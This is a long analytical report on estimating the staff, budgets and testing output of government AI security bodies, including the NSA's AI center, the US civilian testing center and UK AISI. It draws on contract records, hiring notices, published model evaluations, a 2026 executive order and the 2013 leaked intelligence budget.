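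As of December 2026, the effect is still hard to see in defense data because of the 90-day delay. Defense contracts signed just after the order become public only at the end of the month, and the Defense Department accounts for about three-quarters of the contracts in the latest Brookings edition. Civilian records should show the change sooner, so a fall in civilian AI contracts in October without a matching fall in defense would be weak evidence that civilian agencies were cutting back.

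Analysts can search for both sets of terms, but "SI" is a poor search term because intelligence agencies have long used it for "special intelligence", their label for material from intercepted communications, and engineers use it for the International System of Units. An analyst who searches for "SI" alone could count an ordinary signals contract as an AI contract. The analyst can require another word nearby, such as "model", "agent" or "machine learning", and then read a sample of the results to estimate how many are wrong.

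The reporting rules require each contract number to be unique across the government for at least 20 years. For older awards, an analyst can therefore list the contracts that the old search found before the order, then search by number for later changes to them and orders placed under them, even if the new entries use different words.

For new awards, the analyst needs search terms that the order did not change, such as "machine learning", "large language model" and product names. Suppose that in the year before the order, the old search found 700 contracts and these stable terms found 350, half as many. If the stable terms find 400 contracts in the following year, the expected full count is 800, so a search for the old and new names that finds only 600 is probably missing about a quarter. This correction assumes that officials use the stable terms as often as before, which the analyst can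 check by reading a sample of contracts from each year.

If Congress adopts a new legal definition along with the new name, even a search that finds every contract under both names would not measure the same thing before and after the change. Analysts should then start a new series instead of correcting the old one. To compare the two series, they could classify one year's contracts under both definitions and publish both totals.

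## Hiring notices and workforce statistics

Contract records leave out the agencies' own employees, who do most of the model testing. Personnel statistics and job notices can fill part of that gap. The US government publishes monthly data on its civilian employees, but the data omit the NSA, and the Defense Department has had trouble identifying AI workers even in its own records. Open and secret bodies both publish job notices, which are good evidence of the skills a body wants but not of how many people it has.

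### Who the official statistics leave out

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, runs the main dataset on US federal employees. Agencies send it records of job titles, pay, hiring and departures, and it published the March 2026 records about five weeks after the month ended. OPM's *Data Sources* lists the bodies the dataset excludes, including the NSA, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and ODNI. NIST is not on the list, so the data should include CAISI's employees, most likely within NIST's total.

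The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes its own count of government jobs for its monthly employment report, but that count has almost the same gap as OPM's. FRED's *All Employees, Government-All Employees, State Government-All Employees, Federal*, a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, states that the figures exclude the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the geospatial agency, which it lists under a former name. Subtracting OPM's total from the bureau's therefore would not reveal the size of the NSA. Most of the difference would be postal workers, whom only the bureau counts.

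Neither dataset counts military personnel or contractors' employees. The NSA relies on both groups, so even a published total for its civilian staff would understate its workforce.

Britain's Civil Service statistics also leave out the intelligence agencies, but the Intelligence and Security Committee's annual reports have given a staff total for each. GCHQ had about 7,000 staff in the early 2020s. A team the size of UK AISI's technical staff would be about 1.4 percent of that, so GCHQ could open or close one without outsiders noticing a change in the total.

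### AI staff under other job titles

Even if the American data covered every agency, it would be hard to find AI workers in them, because the government has had no occupation code for AI. Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021) looked for these workers under other job titles in *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, a study by CSET and MITRE. They interviewed 31 people, 28 from the armed services and three from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, then chose 12 civilian occupations likely to include people who work on AI and counted everyone in them.

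The total for 2020 was about 157,000 people, a fifth of the department's 770,000 civilians and 12 percent more than in 2016. Computer scientists, a small group within the total, grew by 29 percent. The study could not determine how many of the 157,000 had AI skills. The number would be about 1,600 if 1 percent did and 15,700 if 10 percent did. The total is much broader than a count of people who test or secure AI, because the study included everyone who might help bring AI into use, such as purchasing agents and mechanical engineers. The data came from OPM, which presumably left out the NSA then as it does now.

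Gehlhaus and colleagues concluded that the department had more AI talent than its leaders realized. They asked nearly all of their interviewees whether they agreed, and all of those asked did. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers found interviewees partly through their own contacts and referrals and put the idea to them directly.

The Army instead ran language-processing software over résumés, position descriptions, personnel files and code repositories, and found a "data workforce" of about 27,000 soldiers and civilians. The Marine Corps considered only two of its civilians to be research scientists with AI expertise. The difference is probably due more to the definitions used than to the services themselves.

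A follow-up study, *DOD's Emerging Digital Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner, 2023), found little convergence, based on interviews with more than 25 people from 16 organizations in late 2022. OPM had created an occupation code for data scientists in 2021, but interviewees said that few offices used it. Several organizations planned to keep older titles, such as operations research analyst, and add their own tags to AI posts. The Marine Corps had put its plan for an AI career field on hold for more than two years.

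### A count the Pentagon could not make

The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Defense Department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. Between January 2022 and December 2023, the auditors reviewed plans and interviewed officials from the five military services and six other organizations, including the NSA.

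The department had approved five AI work roles, each with a three-digit code, but had not assigned anyone to enter the codes in its personnel systems. Some parts of the department used their own methods to find AI staff. Managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for example, did informal word searches of personnel records. GAO lists the NSA among the organizations that had begun to identify their AI staff, but its examples come from other organizations.

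GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for finishing the work, set a timeline, and make its workforce plans consistent. In August 2024 the department promised to code the work roles by September 2026, though it said it needed more money, and to finish the related guidance by the end of March 2027. When GAO last updated the status, in September 2025, it had received nothing further. It listed all three recommendations as open and considered only the one about workforce plans partly addressed. That update predates the September 2026 deadline, so it cannot show whether the codes are now in place.

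These findings suggest that secrecy is only part of the problem. Even an official with full clearance could not have given a reliable number for the department's AI workers, because the department had not counted them. The head of the NSA center presumably knows who works there, but anyone estimating AI security staff across the agency would have the same problem defining whom to include.

### From notices to headcount

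Job notices are more specific than personnel statistics. CAISI hires through NIST, and notices on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, usually give a pay range, location, job classification and any clearance requirement. UK AISI's notices usually give salary bands and often name the team. The NSA and GCHQ publish pay and locations on their own recruitment sites, but they tend to use general titles and descriptions. Both require citizenship and a high-level security clearance. Since the September renaming, a search for "artificial intelligence" may miss American notices that use the new term.

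The team name is the most useful of these details for measuring AI safety capacity. If the NSA advertises for a "computer scientist" and assigns some of the people it hires to its AI security center, the center can grow without any notice mentioning it. Gehlhaus and colleagues found a similar problem in personnel records.

An analyst who does find notices for the right team needs three more numbers to turn them into a change in headcount:

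**change in headcount = (notices × posts per notice × share filled) − departures**

Hiring notices rarely give all three figures: the number of posts, the share filled and the number of departures. A single notice may cover one post or several, and USAJOBS lets agencies write "few" or "many" in place of a number. Outsiders can only guess at the share filled, because the notice normally comes down whether or not anyone takes the job. Agencies seldom announce departures below senior level.

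In the invented example below, two teams of 40 people each publish ten notices in a year.

| | Growing team | Shrinking team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start | 40 | 40 |
| Notices | 10 | 10 |
| Posts per notice | 3 | 1 |
| Share filled | 80% | 50% |
| People hired | 24 | 5 |
| Departures | 6 | 12 |
| Staff at the end | 58 | 33 |

An outsider who counted hiring notices would see no difference between the two teams, though one grew by 45 percent and the other shrank by 18 percent. Treating each notice as one new employee would give 50 people for both, which is 8 too few for the first team and 17 too many for the second.

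More notices can signal decline, because people who leave create vacancies. The second team lost 12 people and may have advertised mainly to replace them. If it failed to fill a post and advertised it again, the same vacancy would count twice. At secret agencies, a new employee may wait many months for a clearance, so a notice posted one year may not add to the staff until the next.

Official figures sometimes help estimate how many advertised posts will be filled. In its 2027 budget request, for example, NIST expects to fill about 74 percent of the staff time in CAISSI's new positions in the first year. At that rate, ten notices for one post each would bring in about seven people. Few such figures exist for secret bodies, so an estimate of their headcount from notices should be a range wide enough to include the possibility that the workforce is shrinking.

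### Departures and recruitment at CAISSI

The publicly visible departures from CAISI are mainly among its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him the same month. Fall resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on July 21 in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

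The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure, according to Financial Express. The department made Arvind Raman, who leads NIST, the acting director while it looked for a permanent one. He still held both jobs in November, when the Associated Press mentioned other departures from the center without giving a number.

Replacing a full-time director with someone already on NIST's payroll lowers the center's headcount by one, or about 4 percent of the maximum of 28 that its appropriation can fund. The effect on capacity is probably larger, because an acting director who also runs a large research agency has less time to argue for the center's findings, and potential recruits may hesitate to join a center without a permanent director.

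In the same week as the news of Fall's resignation, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the center could benefit from more resources. He said government has trouble recruiting in general, and more trouble recruiting experts in model testing, who could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted an organization that could attract talented people for temporary government service, or "tours of duty".

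Short tours would make recruiting easier but would also cause regular departures. If a team of 28 people served two-year tours, 14 would leave each year. To replace them at NIST's expected rate of filling posts, the center would have to advertise about 19 posts a year. An outsider could easily mistake 19 new posts at such a small center for a major expansion.

Money is part of the difficulty. FedScoop reports that the center received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, and a flat budget pays for fewer people as salaries rise. A House bill to write the center into law would provide $20 million a year, enough for at most 57 posts at $350,000 each. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, enough for about 285 posts. Even with that funding, the center might not be able to hire so many people, because the cap on ordinary federal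 salaries would remain.

Defense organizations have more ways to recruit than the salary scale suggests. GAO found that they used faster hiring procedures and special pay rates, and that the Air Force repaid up to $30,000 of student loans for people who agreed to serve three years. Even so, the department had concluded that it could not yet compete with industry for large numbers of experienced AI specialists.

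That conclusion is in some tension with the claim by Gehlhaus and colleagues that the department already employs plenty of underused AI talent. Both could be right, since a department can have many engineers who could learn to use AI and few who can test a frontier model. For AI safety capacity, the shortage of experienced specialists matters more. A center with fewer than 30 people may not have time to retrain an operations researcher to evaluate whether a model can break into networks.

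### Staff who move between open and secret bodies

Some people, including a few senior officials, appear in the records of two bodies. Adam Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer cites both as examples of the institute's close links to the rest of government. Beaumont's appointment gave the civilian institute a leader with intelligence experience but did not increase Britain's total headcount. An analyst who credits UK AISI with his expertise should remove him from any estimate for GCHQ.

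In the United States, the administration planned to move the three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. Cairncross has since lost his post to Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. If Davies also takes over his role at the center, a recent Pentagon official will help manage a civilian testing body.

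How these moves affect a headcount depends on who pays the officials. Suppose the center has 25 employees and lends three to the White House while NIST keeps paying them. NIST's payroll still shows 25 people and a list of White House AI staff shows three, so adding the two gives 28, three too many. If the White House hires the three, NIST's payroll falls to 22 and the sum is correct. If they stay at their desks and only report to the White House informally, as the Associated Press described in November, neither payroll changes.

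OPM's data would not settle the matter. It excludes the White House Office, so officials hired there would disappear from the dataset. Kratsios's office is not on the list of exclusions, so people who joined it should appear under a new agency. The same move could therefore appear as a transfer or as three departures from government, depending on which office hired the officials.

The NSA center partly regrouped existing staff, so adding its headcount to an older estimate of the agency's AI security workforce would count some people twice. No government dataset would include the Anthropic engineers reportedly working at the agency, because they are company employees.

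The simplest remedy is to count each person once, under the body that directs most of their work, and to list loans and outside engineers separately. People with two jobs can count as fractions, so Leung would count as half a post at UK AISI if she split her time evenly. These choices noticeably change comparisons with a small center. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If UK AISI had 115 people and CAISI 25, the ratio would be 4.6, and excluding three CAISI staff on loan to the White House would raise it to 5.2.

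## Published guidance and model evaluations

Outsiders can rarely count a secret agency's staff, but they can read its publications. The NSA's security center publishes advice on protecting AI systems, and the two civilian institutes publish results of tests on AI models. A published evaluation is good evidence that a body had the skills, computing power and model access to carry it out. A missing evaluation is much weaker evidence that the body lacked these things, because a government can stop publication without stopping the tests. In June 2026, the White House reportedly told the US civilian center, then called CAISI, to stop publishing model assessments, days after an executive order gave the NSA a central role in secret testing.

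### The NSA center's guidance

The table lists the main AI guidance that the NSA has published or co-signed since 2024. As of late July 2026, most of it appeared on the NSA's web list of AI news.

| Date | Subject | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Deploying AI systems securely | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain |
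| July 2024 | Taking part in the bodies that set technical standards | CISA |
| May 2025 | Protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use | CISA, the FBI, and cyber agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain |
| December 2025 | Adding AI to the systems that control industrial equipment | CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and others |

The NSA's center led the April 2024 and May 2025 documents. The July 2024 report came from a separate partnership between the NSA, CISA and industry. A guide on developing AI systems securely appeared in November 2023, two months after the NSA announced the center.

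A count based on the web list would be unreliable. The list omits the April 2024 guidance, the center's first, and includes a 2022 item about mobile phone networks. It also has nothing from 2026, although *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, was warning that advanced AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defense.

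The guidance shows what the center works on in public and with whom. Most of the documents are security guidance on protecting AI systems from attackers, and none gives a named model's score on a dangerous task. The partners are mostly other cyber agencies, including GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, so the documents are also among the few public records of AI safety work funded by Britain's Single Intelligence Account.

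The center's published documents are almost no help in estimating its size. If each document took five people three months, including the time needed to agree on the text with other governments, then publishing four in 20 months would have occupied the equivalent of three full-time staff. A center with 10 employees could have done that, as could one with 500. Several agencies shared the writing, so the center may have needed fewer than three.

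On its web page, the center promises to "detect and counter" weaknesses in AI systems but gives no examples of any it has found. In September 2024 the NSA featured the center's chief, Tahira Mammen, on its podcast, but the episode did not disclose how many people she managed.

### What the civilian institutes publish

UK AISI's main summary of its testing, the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, draws on two years of results. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. The time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Producing such figures requires testing successive models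 in comparable ways for years, so they are strong evidence of sustained capacity. However, they are evidence about the past, since some of the results were two years old when first published.

The same announcement calls the institute's testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world. The claim may be true of the bodies that publish their size, but nobody outside government could check it against the NSA.

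The American center has published fewer results. Since September 2025, its assessments of particular models have all concerned Chinese ones.

| Model | Testing | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | One of them within a week of its release in January 2025 | September 30, 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Late 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Finished July 8, 2026 | July 17, 2026 |
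| Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Within a week of its release on July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 |

Four of these five reports fall within fiscal 2026, so the statement that the center has stopped publishing can apply only to part of 2026. NIST also expects to publish four frontier-model reports in 2027 if Congress gives the center no extra money.

The first row shows how far publication can lag behind testing. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security, a law and policy site, that he saw the center test DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated. The center had therefore already assessed a Chinese model by the spring of 2025, but a measure based on its publications would have missed this ability.

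The center also runs many more tests than it reports. In early May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. By then it had published about five assessments of particular models, including two done with UK AISI in 2024. That is roughly one report for every eight evaluations, though it is unclear what the center counts as one evaluation, and a single report can cover several models.

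A good report reveals more about capacity than a budget line does. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the center ran its tests. Staff downloaded the Chinese model, which anyone can do, and ran it on rented Nvidia chips. They compared it with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so the center must have had the companies' cooperation. Four of the tests were private ones the center had written. An outsider can conclude that in the summer of 2026 the center had skilled evaluators, some computing power and privileged access to leading American models. The report does not indicate how many people did the work or what it cost.

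*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is similar evidence for two governments. The institutes tested the model on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Because the report is joint, adding the two institutes' publication counts together would count it twice.

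Besides model assessments, NIST's list of the center's publications up to early June includes guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, and agreements with other organizations. Counting documents would give a two-page agreement the same weight as a report on months of testing.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models" based on a secret threshold. NIST, which did most earlier federal work on AI testing, has only a consultative role, according to National Law Review.

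Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Developers that join give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners", which can include companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order moved work toward the body that publishes least. Cyber ability is one of the main subjects of CAISI's public reports, and some officials thought the order asked a new group to do what the center already did, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. A national security memo from the same week mentions security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it does not formally replace the center's work on biological and chemical weapons.

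### What stopped in June and what continued

On June 9 the Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The sources said the center was still evaluating models internally. They also said that in May the White House had made the center remove its announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. In its reply to the Journal, the White House praised Cairncross and neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

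Several later documents repeat the claim without adding evidence. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on June 26 to ask that the center's research be published "to the extent possible", and Budd (2026) cites the Journal as the source for the halt. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department on August 13 why the center "was blocked from publishing", and Khanna (2026) also relies on public reporting, so neither letter independently confirms the Journal's article.

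The center's own publications are better evidence, and they show that testing continued during the reported halt. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. According to CAISI (2026), the center finished its assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17. This agrees with the Journal's sources and with two people who told Transformer in July that model testing was going on as before. The assessment is dated July 8 but quotes Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so someone edited it after July 8. The nine-day delay could have been ordinary preparation or a wait for permission.

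The Kimi K3 report followed on July 23 and was updated on August 12. Yet the Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began in August to ask why. Budd's letter shows that at least one senator had already asked in June.

Two explanations could fit all these dates. The instruction may have been temporary, as the Journal described it, and lapsed by mid-July, in which case the center published two reports and then stopped again for reasons that are not public. Or officials may have blocked everything except the center's reports on Chinese models, which Budd praised it for publishing. The second explanation is harder to test because the center had reported only on Chinese models for months before the halt.

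The content may have changed under either explanation. CAISI says it warned of censorship in DeepSeek's models in its 2025 report on the company. The GLM-5.2 report covers general abilities, cyber abilities, security and safeguards, but has no section on censorship. Khanna complained in August that the center was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. If he was right, part of the center's testing was no longer public even though it was still publishing reports.

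The center probably released no model assessments between late July and late November, but NIST's web pages cannot confirm this. On November 24 the center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, featured the GLM-5.2 assessment among its news but not the newer Kimi K3 report, so the page does not list everything the center has published.

Publication dates alone would not have revealed the June instruction, because only press reports can show whether a publication was suppressed or just slow. The center published nothing on a particular model between May 1 and July 17, a gap of 77 days. The previous gap, between the Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 reports, lasted about five months, and nobody reported a ban during that time. The gap that began on July 23 had lasted four months by late November, so it was also shorter than the one before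 the DeepSeek V4 report.

The events of June and July support the idea that published output can fall to zero while capacity remains. The evidence is weaker for the autumn, because there is no comparable record of how much testing continued after August, and the center has lost staff since then. A long gap in publication could now reflect secrecy, a shrinking team, or both.

### Developers' reports as evidence of testing

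AI companies publish reports, usually called system cards, with their major models, and some name the outside bodies that tested the model. These reports are useful because the White House can tell CAISI to remove a web page but has less control over what a company says in its own report. The agreements that CAISI had to delete from its website in May remained visible because Microsoft had issued its own statement about them, which also mentioned a similar agreement with UK AISI.

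Transformer wrote in July that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. If this is right, it is evidence that UK AISI contributed more to making those models safer. Transformer is the only source for the comparison and does not quote the relevant passages.

The claim also covers only the findings that companies credited, and a body can test a model without receiving credit. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows that it had GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with safeguards switched off, and Transformer itself reports that the center appears to have tested Anthropic's newer models days before the government had them taken offline. The center may also have sent its findings to officials instead of the companies. Developers do sometimes credit the center, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it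 said the center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf.

Secrecy could explain part of the difference. The center's stated mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the agreements it signed in May allow tests in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A company could not describe the results of a classified test in a public report.

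Companies also choose which findings to include in what they publish. A developer gains credibility by naming a respected government tester but has less reason to describe a flaw it could not fix. Two institutes might find the same number of problems and receive different credit because one reported them early enough for the company to fix them before launch. Counting credited findings therefore favors bodies that work closely with developers, as UK AISI does, over bodies that report to ministers or generals.

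The method has found very little about the NSA. An analyst who finds no mention of the agency in system cards can conclude only that companies chose not to mention it or were not free to.

### The NSA's wish for "all the models"

On August 27, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency was talking to developers to gain "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He named no companies and would not confirm whether any developer had given the NSA a model before release. He also did not say whether the voluntary testing program was fully running, almost four weeks after the order's deadline. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the agency as taking a key role in the program.

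The agency's wish for access implies that it did not yet have all the access it wanted, and it could also lose some of what it had. DiMolfetta reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The agency's safety capacity probably fell that month, at least in some offices, without any change in its staff or budget.

Kosiba's remark does not show how much of the access would be for testing. ExecutiveGov links the talks to the June order on model testing and to a separate directive, mainly about AI use. That directive calls on intelligence agencies to give their staff the best models quickly and to avoid depending on one supplier. Even if the NSA obtained every model on the market, outsiders couldn't tell how much its safety capacity had risen.

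"All" also covers more than the testing program does. In August the White House told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. The NSA can still download and test these models, but the exclusion may help explain why the center's latest public reports are about Chinese open-weight models, since they fall outside the classified process. This explanation is only a guess, because both July reports came out before the White House announced the exclusion.

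### Arguments over a secret benchmark

The best argument for classifying the cyber benchmark is that hostile governments could learn from it. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) opposes the order's secrecy but accepts that classification stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can and cannot detect. If the tests draw on weaknesses in real American systems, publishing them would also give attackers a list of targets.

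Private tests are also harder to game. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was about as good at coding as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about 12 percentage points behind Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, the gap was 19 points, and GLM-5.2 was also well behind the older Opus 4.6. Part of the difference between the two gaps may come from what the tests measure, but GLM-5.2's training data may also have included the public problems.

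The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this concentration of authority weakens the framework's credibility because no outside expert can catch errors. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. She also warned that freedom of information requests would not reach the criteria or the results. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to give key documents about the program to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

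Errors in benchmarks are common enough that it matters whether outsiders can check them. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of the ability to exploit software flaws, in the center's July 17 report and 24 percent in the joint report with UK AISI. The difference is small and probably comes from how the testers ran the model or calculated the score, but readers can notice it and ask about it. If the benchmark were secret, a similar difference could determine whether a model crossed the threshold, and only people with a clearance could object.

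The federation proposes a compromise in which research centers that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the centers MITRE runs, would check the NSA's assessments. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers, but several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be a stronger check on errors than on political pressure. The federation acknowledges that adding another assessor would take time, which could be a problem if the government has a model for only 30 days.

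The two sides disagree more about the results than about the test questions. CAISI already keeps some of its questions private while publishing the scores, the margins of error and a description of what each test measures. The NSA could probably do much the same with a cyber benchmark and report, without naming any models, how many it had tested and how many had crossed the threshold. Those two numbers would reveal little to an adversary and would be the first public measure of how much model testing the agency does.

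## Oversight reports, testimony and leaks

Some figures that governments do not publish reach the public through auditors, lawmakers and leakers. In 2013 a leak let outsiders compare their estimates of American spy agencies' budgets with the real numbers. The estimate for the NSA was close, but the estimates for the CIA were far too low. Nobody has been able to repeat the check since. More recent disclosures include a secret $9 billion request for computer chips and an audit that found three people in a Pentagon office meant to have ten.

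### The 2013 leak

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave the Washington Post the budget that the spy agencies had sent to Congress for fiscal 2013. The Post published *U.S. Spy Network’s Successes, Failures and Objectives Detailed in ‘Black Budget’ Summary* on August 29, 2013. According to *Revealed*, a version of Gellman and Miller's article that The Independent reprinted, the 178-page summary covered 16 agencies with 107,035 employees.

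The leaked budget totaled $52.6 billion. Common Dreams' *'Black Budget' Revealed* (2013) reported that this far exceeded outside estimates, but the government had published the same total 18 months earlier. The match is good evidence that the document was genuine. The new information was how the agencies divided the money. Dark Reading (2013) listed the three largest shares, which the table compares with earlier outside estimates. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) runs the spy satellites.

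| Agency | Outside estimate | Leaked request for 2013 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | No figure given | $14.7B | Far too low |
| NSA | $10B to $10.5B (June 2013) | $10.8B | 3 to 7 percent too low |
| NRO | $7B and $10B (2004) | $10.3B | Unclear, because the estimates were nine years old |

The NSA estimate came from Steven Aftergood, who ran the government secrecy program at the Federation of American Scientists. CNN Money's *What the NSA costs taxpayers* (2013) quoted him on June 7, almost three months before the Post published the budget. He estimated that the NSA received about 14 percent of a combined 2012 intelligence total of $75 billion, or $10.5 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013) rounded this to about $10 billion.

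The true error is less certain than it appears in the table. The $10.8 billion was for the Consolidated Cryptologic Program, which also pays for codebreakers in the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Leaked 'black budget'*. So the NSA's own share was smaller. But the leaked budget left out $23 billion for intelligence work that directly supports the military, and the NSA may have received some of that.

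The leaked figures were also budget requests, and automatic cuts later reduced the National Intelligence Program by about 7 percent. A cut of the same proportion would have left the cryptologic program with about $10.0 billion. Aftergood's estimate was probably within 10 or 15 percent of what the NSA received, but the leak does not support a more exact judgment.

Gellman and Miller wrote that the CIA's budget "vastly exceeds outside estimates", without saying what those estimates were. They also wrote that it was nearly 50 percent larger than the NSA's, although the CIA's $14.7 billion is only 36 percent more than the NSA's $10.8 billion. Their comparison would be right if they counted about $10 billion for the NSA by leaving out the military codebreakers, but they did not explain how they calculated it.

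The CIA grew quickly after 2001, with its staff rising from about 17,000 to 21,575, and overtook the NSA, which outsiders had long thought of as the largest agency. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that outside estimates work better for an agency whose share of the total is stable. AI programs are changing quickly, so estimates of their cost are more likely to go wrong as the CIA estimates did.

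The estimates for the NRO show how outsiders can estimate a classified budget from one published number. In the 1990s, a government commission published a chart of agency budgets without amounts. The Defense Mapping Agency, which was on the chart, had published its own budget of $826 million, so a reader could measure its bar and work out the scale. A bar seven and a half times as tall would represent about $6.2 billion, the amount Arms Control Wonk (2004) assumed for the NRO in fiscal 1996. The blog projected this forward to about $10 billion in 2004, while press estimates were around $7 billion. We can't tell which was right from the leaked 2013 figure of $10.3 billion, because intelligence spending grew considerably between 2004 and 2013.

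### From an agency to a team

Even a 7 percent error in estimating an agency's budget is enormous compared with the budget of a team inside it. Seven percent of $10.8 billion is about $760 million, or 76 times the $10 million that Congress appropriates for the American civilian center. An outsider could estimate the NSA's budget as accurately as Aftergood did and still learn nothing about the cost of its AI security center.

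The leak also shows that estimating staff numbers from secret budgets is unreliable. The cryptologic program had 35,000 employees and cost about $309,000 per employee, while the CIA cost about $681,000 per employee. Applying the CIA's ratio to the cryptologic program's budget would give an estimate of fewer than 16,000 employees, less than half the real number.

The leaked budget book contained lines as small as a testing team's budget. The NSA planned to spend $48.6 million on research into "coping with information overload", less than half of 1 percent of the cryptologic program. Nobody outside the government could have estimated that figure. A more recent book may well have a similar line for the AI security center, but even another leak might not make it public, because the Post withheld about 90 percent of the document it had.

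No later disclosure allows a similar check. ODNI still publishes only the total for the National Intelligence Program, and even that can change. ODNI's *DNI Releases Updated Budget Figure for FY 2014 Appropriations* (2013) raised the fiscal 2014 request from $48.2 billion to $52.2 billion, less than three months after the first announcement, by adding money for overseas military operations. The satellite and mapping agencies have released budget books since 2013, but officials blacked out the amounts an outsider would need.

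The 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004 that the government publish each intelligence agency's total budget. Officials had argued in court that publishing even a combined total would create pressure to reveal more (The New York Times, 2005). The government has now published the combined total for almost two decades, but this has not led it to publish any individual agency's budget.

### The secret $9 billion request

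In May 2026, current and former American officials told the New York Times that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. The article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, does not name the officials. According to Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets*, officials also told The Information about the request. The two outlets may have spoken to the same people, so their reports may not be independent confirmations.

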